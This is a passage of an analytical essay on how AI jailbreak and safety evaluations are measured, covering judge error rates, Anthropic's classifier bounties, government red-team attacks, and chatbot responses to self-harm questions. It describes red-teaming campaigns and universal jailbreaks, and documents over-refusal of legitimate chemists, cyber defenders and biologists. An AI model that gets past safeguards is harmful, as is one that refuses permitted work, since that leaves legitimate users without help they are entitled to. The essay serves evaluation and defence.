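Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts for their comparison, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. The prompts succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, when they were sent once without changes. In some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. One prompt in the adult-content category was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

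The political prompts had a similar problem. Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks on this topic succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. The policy prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

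The clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. It was also the only one of the ten questions that Llama 3 refused in the sample responses Chu and colleagues published. Many of the others asked only whether the model could do something. For instance, one asked if it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, and Llama 3 asked for more details.

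One team judged the seven borderline prompts by its own reading of a policy that OpenAI has since revised, and a stricter reader could count all seven as violations. The category's success rate therefore depends heavily on how readers classify these prompts, which isn't apparent from the rate alone.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare across prompt categories. If a model fails more often on political prompts than on prompts about crime, the political ones may have been easier to comply with, since nobody calibrated the two sets for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception for prompts sampled from real use, where the rates would show how often the model complies with each kind of harmful request in practice.

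### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with equal tries and well-chosen prompts, the judge can distort a comparison. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises as successful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. If a fraction a of attacks succeed, the judge correctly flags TPR × a of the total. The remaining 1 - a fail, and it wrongly flags FPR × (1 - a). Adding the two gives

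expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 - a).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with a judge that is equally accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B and 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A. System A looks safer by 14 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the judge, which misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

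The measured rate equals the true rate, a, only when a = FPR / (FPR + 1 - TPR), which is 0.75 for system B and 0.40 for system A. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above. The developer of a very safe model therefore faces the largest overstatement of vulnerability. With system B's false positive rate, a model that never failed would still have a measured rate of 30%.

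Real judges do err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several messages, compared judges with people on responses from five models. A GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3, and Llama Guard marked many harmless responses as unsafe.

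Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and jailbreak method. Fairness researchers do the same for groups of people and call the results disaggregated error rates.

### How often judges are wrong

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better on average than guessing. Neither changing the threshold nor averaging the judges' scores solved the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

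But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on all responses was probably much higher.

*GuidedBench* (2025) reached a result far more favourable to model judges. Two experts labelled a random sample of 700 of its 32,491 responses, and three model judges agreed with them 88.5% to 97.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time.

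The two findings may be compatible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and a judge classifies them all correctly. If it classifies only 55 of the other 100 correctly, it still agrees with people 95.5% of the time. The attack success rate depends mostly on those 100 difficult responses, so a judge can agree with people very often overall and still estimate the rate poorly. The studies also used different models and judges, so this may not be the whole explanation.

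The judge's errors matter most when an attacker generates many responses, because a standard evaluation counts the goal as achieved if the judge flags any one of them as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on generating many responses. That attack had the lowest rate once the results were corrected for the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting a success.

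Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, by as much as 0.24. Deliberate attacks on the judges made some of them classify every harmful response as safe. A developer may therefore see a low attack success rate because the attack fooled the judge.

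Some researchers now report results from several judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for long conversations, does so because its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. Comparing judges helps show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge, but they may still make the same mistakes.

### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

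a = (measured rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR).

This gives (0.60 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.50 for system B and (0.46 - 0.16) / (0.76 - 0.16) = 0.50 for system A. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating the error rates from a sample of responses that people have labelled. In one of their examples, a judge with the same error rates as for system B produces a raw score of 0.3, and about 200 labelled responses are enough to narrow the uncertainty range to a tenth.

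Estimating the error rates once and reusing them for every model can produce a less accurate result than no correction. Applying system B's error rates to system A gives (0.46 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30), or about 0.27, which is much further from the true rate of 0.50 than the uncorrected 0.46.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking TPR - FPR for each model before sharing a correction. A small difference makes the corrected rate unstable because the formula divides by it. If the difference varies between models, they should not share a correction. Fiedler treats similar values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing. In the example above, the difference is 0.60 for both systems, yet sharing the correction fails badly.

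Fiedler tested this on exam questions, not safety. In biology, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying a shared correction to the biology results put the less accurate model first with high confidence. Safety researchers have no obvious reason to expect their judges to be more consistent, so a corrected comparison probably needs human labels for each model.

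### What one verified failure proves

A security researcher can reply that a single verified failure proves a flaw, whatever the success rate. Once a person has confirmed that a model gave out information it was meant to withhold, the number of tries, the choice of prompts and the judge's average accuracy don't change that finding. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and they exempt red teaming that only looks for examples from their criticism.

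A response that an unreliable judge has flagged as a successful attack proves very little, but a verified success within the threat model is enough to refute a strict claim of robustness, as the first section explained. CAISI describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, so all 13 are vulnerable, even if participants tried harder against some than others.

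With this reply, the main conclusion about the 12 defences in the previous section also stands, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand. Even without such checks, a very high success rate can remain high after correcting for judge error. If a judge wrongly flagged 30% of failed attacks as successes, a measured rate of 95% for single responses would still mean that at least about 93% of the attacks had succeeded.

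A single successful attack can prove that a flaw exists, but it doesn't support claims that one model is safer than another, that a new jailbreak beats an old one, or that an update has halved the risk. These are claims about rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates the difference with a calculation. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and a test of 520 prompts finds one failure. That failure proves the flaw exists, whichever rate is correct. But the tester should have expected about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so the result is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5%.

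Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also calculates which failure rates a test with no failures can rule out. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 independent prompts is (1 - p)^520. This falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, so a clean result rules out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The test is useful for detecting common failures but can easily miss rare ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass about 95% of the time.

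The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers often write many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 prompts and results within a template have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The 0.57% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries, so the tests don't represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

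When an attacker adapts to each response, a hundred connected attempts are closer to one trial than to a hundred. How much a failed campaign shows about a model's safety then depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's example, a campaign defeats 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign also defeats 85% of safe models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Its success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a developer can't judge from that figure alone how reassuring a failed campaign is.

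The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results can depend on who is on the red team, what instructions they receive and the number of rounds.

### Harms that people define differently

A verified failure is convincing only when people agree on what counts as a failure. Nobody disputes the result when an attacker extracts a password, but people do disagree about whether a remark is a stereotype or hate speech. A stereotype may also be visible only across many responses, as when a model makes nearly every nurse in its stories female. A researcher has to measure how often this happens, so the problems with rates apply here too.

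*StereoTales* (2026) separates finding a pattern from judging it harmful. It first looked for statistical associations between characters' attributes in model-written stories. It then asked 247 people in the UK to rate 50 associations each, saying whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it was common in real-world data. Readers can therefore inspect the success criterion. However, people in other countries might judge the same associations differently.

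An attack success rate can also depend on the details of how harm is defined. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) examines the labelling rules for FairPrism, a dataset of stereotyping and demeaning text. Under these rules, a remark about a whole social group was "very" stereotyping or demeaning, but one about a person assumed to belong to the group was only "somewhat" so. Counting only the "very" cases would leave out insults aimed at individuals, which some targets might consider worse.

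Other measures of stereotyping produce different kinds of numbers. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) compared three and concluded that their methods and scales were fundamentally incomparable. One uses a program that scores how positive a text is, which may miss patronising praise. Comparing one model's score on this measure with another model's score on a different measure would fail Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, just as comparing one response with 392 did.

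In interviews for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), several people who build AI systems said that disagreement over representational harms made it harder to tell whether a measure was valid or reliable. One, who speaks a European language with few resources for measuring these harms, had considered developing a test in that language but decided that too few people would adopt it.

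Another problem is that automated judges may share the stereotypes they are supposed to detect. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) therefore treats its own judge's scores as rough indicators. Giving the judge a better definition may not help much. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A researcher who adopts an affected community's definition of a slur, for example, would still need people who understand that definition to check the judge's verdicts.

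## Classifiers on frontier models and the users they wrongly refuse

Companies also use automated judges as safeguards. A classifier screens a chatbot's conversations while people are using it, so a mistake denies someone an answer instead of distorting a test score. In early 2025 Anthropic introduced filters of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and outsiders have since spent thousands of hours attacking them.

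### From written rules to two filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules defining permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers know which category each example came from, so nobody has to label it by hand. They translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the filters learn to recognise forbidden content in many forms. They also add harmless text from contractors.

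Two classifiers are trained on this material. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

The permitted categories protect ordinary users and also help against attackers. Training examples from these categories improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a filter that separates permitted from prohibited text well can use a stricter threshold without more false refusals. The written rules also let Anthropic respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating fresh examples. But if the rules are wrong about which work is legitimate, the filters will learn the same error.

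### One method for many questions

Sharma and colleagues' threat model focuses on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field, rather than on every harmful answer. They reason that someone without expertise needs specific help with each of many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right. A method that works on one question in ten would not get such a person very far.

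Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which they do not present as an estimate of risk. In the model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all steps of a ten-step process only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). The independence assumption favours the defence, since a method that works on one question may well work on the next. The attacker might also fill the gaps from other sources.

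### The bounty and the public trial

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417) and earned $95,000 in total.

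None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. A software error made one report seem to succeed by letting through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this error to the deployment, not the classifier. Because an attacker would still have benefited, the researchers recommend testing both.

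The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The paper's low refusal figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human attackers had not targeted it when the paper appeared. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when its rules covered all four kinds of weapon.

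The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase as not statistically significant. A sample of that size can rule out a large increase across all users, but it contains too few specialists to show how the filter treats them.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system guarded by the classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The trial drew 339 participants, who spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

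The trial showed that a universal jailbreak of the classifiers was possible, and Anthropic had never claimed otherwise. Conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They could use a program to check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

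As with Kaur's failed campaigns, the value of this result depends on whether the same people could have broken a weaker system. There is some evidence that they could, because the successful reports didn't include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, either by eliciting long answers or by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless. But participants could earn the bounty with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for better attacks. The bounty is good evidence that the prototype made attacks much harder, but weaker evidence about what a richer or more patient attacker could achieve.

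### Cheaper versions and outside attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three successors with its own version of the original design. The successors judge each answer together with the question that prompted it. The last two save money by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive filter. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

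| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| First successor | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Second successor | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's computing overhead at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The improvement in security is less certain than this reduction because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If the queries were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. But the queries were not independent, and Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between tests.

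Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the original design in the table, and both intermediate versions refused queries less often than the final one. The announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. Someone would have to read the blocked messages to find out how often the filter was wrong.

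Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the second successor's bounty had also found none, but experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. A system can therefore pass a bounty and still have a flaw that better-equipped people can find.

Government testers have had similar success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models by posing as an attacker. Xander Davies, who works there, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the institute had broken every system it tested, although the time required for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

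In February 2026 the institute announced a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Anthropic confirmed the attack would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack took months to develop, and the institute points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. That is a fair defence of the original claim, but an expert can pass a working method on to people who could not have invented it, so the protection also depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and responds. The attack also defeated OpenAI's filter, and both companies have added measures against it.

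### Refusals of chemists and cyber defenders

All these tests measure whether forbidden answers reach the user. Sharma and colleagues also measured how often their chemical-weapons filter blocked harmless questions. That rate varied greatly with the difficulty of the chemistry.

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| General Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
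| Real users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The figures for conversations exclude those that Claude would have refused without the classifiers, which made up another 3.6% of the chemistry conversations. The 26% figure comes from exam questions, which differ from chemists' everyday work, so it doesn't estimate how often the filter would refuse working chemists. But the filter clearly had trouble distinguishing advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues expected the problem to shrink.

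*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), by a team at Scale Labs, analyses 2,390 interactions between language models and students in an American cybersecurity competition. The students were defending live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The study did not test Constitutional Classifiers, but it shows how safety measures can treat people in a profession whose ordinary vocabulary sounds threatening.

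The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. It was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker uses them), 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for help with reading system logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, a fault similar to Perspective's.

Students who said they were authorised were refused more often. When the researchers removed such statements from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model has good reason to give a claim of authorisation little weight, since an attacker can type the same sentence, but much less reason to treat it as a sign of danger. Campbell recommends handling authorisation through the system around the model, where someone can check it, rather than in the prompt.

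Campbell also writes that attackers face no equivalent constraint, which goes too far. An attacker who uses the same model will run into many of the same refusals. But the attacker can lie, take time to rephrase, or switch to a model without safeguards, while a defender in the middle of an incident may have neither the time nor their employer's permission to do the same.

### How a small average hides a large refusal rate

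Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot receives a million harmless messages a day. Toxicologists send 1,000 of them.

| Users | Harmless messages | Wrongly refused | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The company can truthfully report a false-refusal rate of 0.05%, yet the filter refuses about 30% of the toxicologists' questions. If a toxicologist asks ten questions in a day, and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 - 0.7^10, or about 97%. The first section used the same formula for an attacker's repeated attempts.

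The average also limits how high a group's false-refusal rate can be. If r is the overall false-refusal rate and s is the group's share of harmless messages, the group's own rate can't exceed r/s, which it reaches when every false refusal falls on that group. Here that is 0.0005/0.001, or 50%. With an average of 0.05%, the rate for toxicologists could therefore be anywhere from zero to 50%, and the range is wider for smaller professions.

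A developer who tracks only the average false refusal rate can also fix the wrong problem. Eliminating every false refusal among users who aren't toxicologists would lower the average from 0.05% to 0.03%, an apparent improvement of 40%, but toxicologists would be wrongly refused as often as before.

### Specialists the rules exclude on purpose

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. The technology site VKTR reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Yet according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model, so the user may still get an answer, but a weaker one.

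Anthropic defends the choice by arguing that Fable 5 could really help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a broad filter let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner. It later rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that biology-related switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%. The change should mostly benefit people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions.

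Professional biologists gained much less. The revised rules still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question, Anthropic would not count that as a false positive, because the rules call for the block. It is still a false refusal by the definition used here, because the request was legitimate. A developer that measures errors only against its own rules could therefore report an error rate near zero while refusing legitimate requests from an entire profession.

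The rule may still be justified, because a filter that has only text to go on may be unable to distinguish the vaccine researcher from an impostor, and a mistake could be catastrophic. But the policy burdens legitimate researchers, and an honest account of the safeguard would include them.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models. Within days, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Hiding the safeguard relied, to a small degree, on security by obscurity. It also left wrongly affected users with no way to complain, since they didn't know that anything had happened.

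A security finding then led to further burdens on ordinary users. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, and that no tester had discovered a universal jailbreak. The directive gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. If this account is accurate, the finding did not refute Anthropic's claim, which concerned universal jailbreaks, but the government evidently applied a stricter standard.

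Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

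### Who may use the less restricted model

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are also a single underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for organisations and people Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one broad test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The difference is tiny because few of those tasks trigger a filter, but a virologist's work might trigger one repeatedly throughout the day.

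Biologists apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security workers apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
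| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

This largely follows Campbell's recommendation. Anthropic checks identity documents and business records, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. Defense Access covers several of the tasks the students were refused help with. But approval makes an account worth stealing, so Anthropic requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. By default, it also keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse. This monitoring can catch an attack spread over many messages, which a filter that checks each exchange separately may miss, but it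 reduces legitimate users' privacy somewhat.

The entry requirements favour established organisations. An independent researcher can obtain Defense Access with a photo ID and a paid subscription, but can't apply for the level that allows exploit development. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Each requirement makes sense as a check against impostors, but together they may exclude a competent newcomer, or someone in a country where the certificates are expensive or rare.

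Anthropic's earlier choices also favoured large or critical users. Project Glasswing was its first access scheme for cyber defenders. When Anthropic expanded the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, it said it would next give priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Biologists waited longer than cyber defenders. In August 2026 Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences scheme, and other biology and chemistry researchers had to use its weaker Opus models.

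Rejected applicants to the cyber programme keep access to the general models and can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. When Fable 5 or 5.1 switches a user to a weaker model, Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying, which it says often helps. An attacker would do the same, so the advice helps legitimate users only to the extent that rewording can get a request past the filter.

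The published criteria establish who may apply, but judging whether the system is fair would require approval rates and waiting times by country, profession and size of organisation. It would also require false-refusal rates for approved users and for legitimate specialists who were turned down or never applied.

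## Self-harm safeguards and whether the user is an attacker

A safeguard against self-harm mainly protects the user, while Anthropic's weapons filters protect other people from the user. A user in distress may have no wish to defeat the safeguard but may still repeat or reword a blocked question, which can make the conversation look like an attack. A nurse, a novelist or a worried parent might send the same messages. Identity checks like those Anthropic uses for biologists would not help much, because someone with a professional reason to ask may also be at risk.

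Researchers have tested these safeguards both with and without assuming that the user is an attacker. In one 2025 study, researchers treat the user as someone trying to get past the safeguard, while another from that year tests whether chatbots answer single questions as clinicians think they should.

### Scripted attempts to get past the safeguard

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) scripted two conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide. Each opens with a request that makes the user's intention plain. The user never takes back that request, and in later messages tries to get the chatbot to help anyway.

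Schoene and Canca ran the scripts on six chatbot products. The safeguards failed in four products on the self-harm script and in two on the suicide script. Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT failed both, while Pi and the free version of ChatGPT withstood both. A practising doctor reviewed the chatbots' claims and confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm. Schoene and Canca notified four of the companies before publishing and left out their strongest prompts.

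The failures are serious, but the count of four depends on how failure is defined, and Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no threshold. They count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing the self-harm script but write that it gave no explicit methods and never went beyond general academic information. It might pass under a stricter definition of failure. Two scripts also can't show how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use.

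Schoene and Canca argue that once a user has disclosed an intention to self-harm, the safeguard should become much harder to switch off. They draw partly on suicide prevention, where slowing a person down between thought and action can avert an impulsive act. This suggests that self-harm safeguards should be judged differently from weapons filters. An attacker who gets past a weapons filter on the tenth try has the information, and the earlier refusals no longer matter. Nine refusals, and the time they take, may still have helped a person in crisis, even though the tenth answer is dangerous.

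They concede that their rule would not stop a user who hides the intention from the start. Blocking the information for everyone would stop such a user, but it would also block legitimate uses.

### Questions that clinicians rated

Ryan McBain and colleagues took the other approach in a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics and policy, suicide attempts, and requests for therapeutic guidance. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated, on a five-point scale, the risk that someone could use a direct answer to each question to harm themselves. The researchers then used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk categories, from very low to very high.

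The researchers asked each of three models every question 100 times and collected 9,000 responses. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, they tested ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. Two team members then labelled each response as either direct (giving the specific information requested) or indirect.

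At the extremes, the chatbots mostly responded as the clinicians' ratings implied they should. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that none of them ever directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones directly, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time. For high-risk questions, the rate of direct answers was 78% for ChatGPT, 69% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. ChatGPT answered low-risk questions slightly less often than high-risk ones, at 73%.

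ChatGPT was both too permissive and too cautious. It often answered questions about lethality, but it frequently avoided low-risk requests for help, such as a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Schoene and Canca's scripts could not have revealed this excess caution, because their test counts refusal as success.

The 9,000 responses show precisely how the chatbots treated these 30 questions, but they are much weaker evidence of how the chatbots would treat others. Only five questions were in the high-risk category, so ChatGPT could have reached 78% by answering four of them nearly every time and refusing the fifth.

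The labels also omit much that matters to a person in distress. A bare refusal and a sympathetic offer of help both count as indirect, although the researchers separately recorded whether the chatbot suggested seeking help. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline.

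The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only single exchanges, that a chatbot may have refused because of a keyword rather than because it recognised the risk, and that different clinicians might have rated the questions differently.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found the same pattern across four studies. Chatbots were close to clinical benchmarks when risk was very low or very high, but unreliable in between. In one study, GPT-4o recommended hospital admission for every veteran, regardless of how acute the case was. A test that checked only for dangerous answers would not count this as an error, even though unnecessary admission has drawbacks for the patient.

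### Both tests on newer models

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reran both tests on three GPT-5 models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

All the GPT-5 models and Ash scored close to 100% on Schoene and Canca's scripts. This is a real improvement, but the test is static. The scripts had been public for months, and Schoene and Canca had notified OpenAI.

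The newer models did not improve consistently on the clinicians' questions. The table shows how often each model gave a direct answer. Ash's figure for very-high-risk questions is calculated from its overall average and its rates in the other categories.

| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Low | 89–93% | 89–93% | 89–93% | 26.6% |
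| Medium | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| High | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

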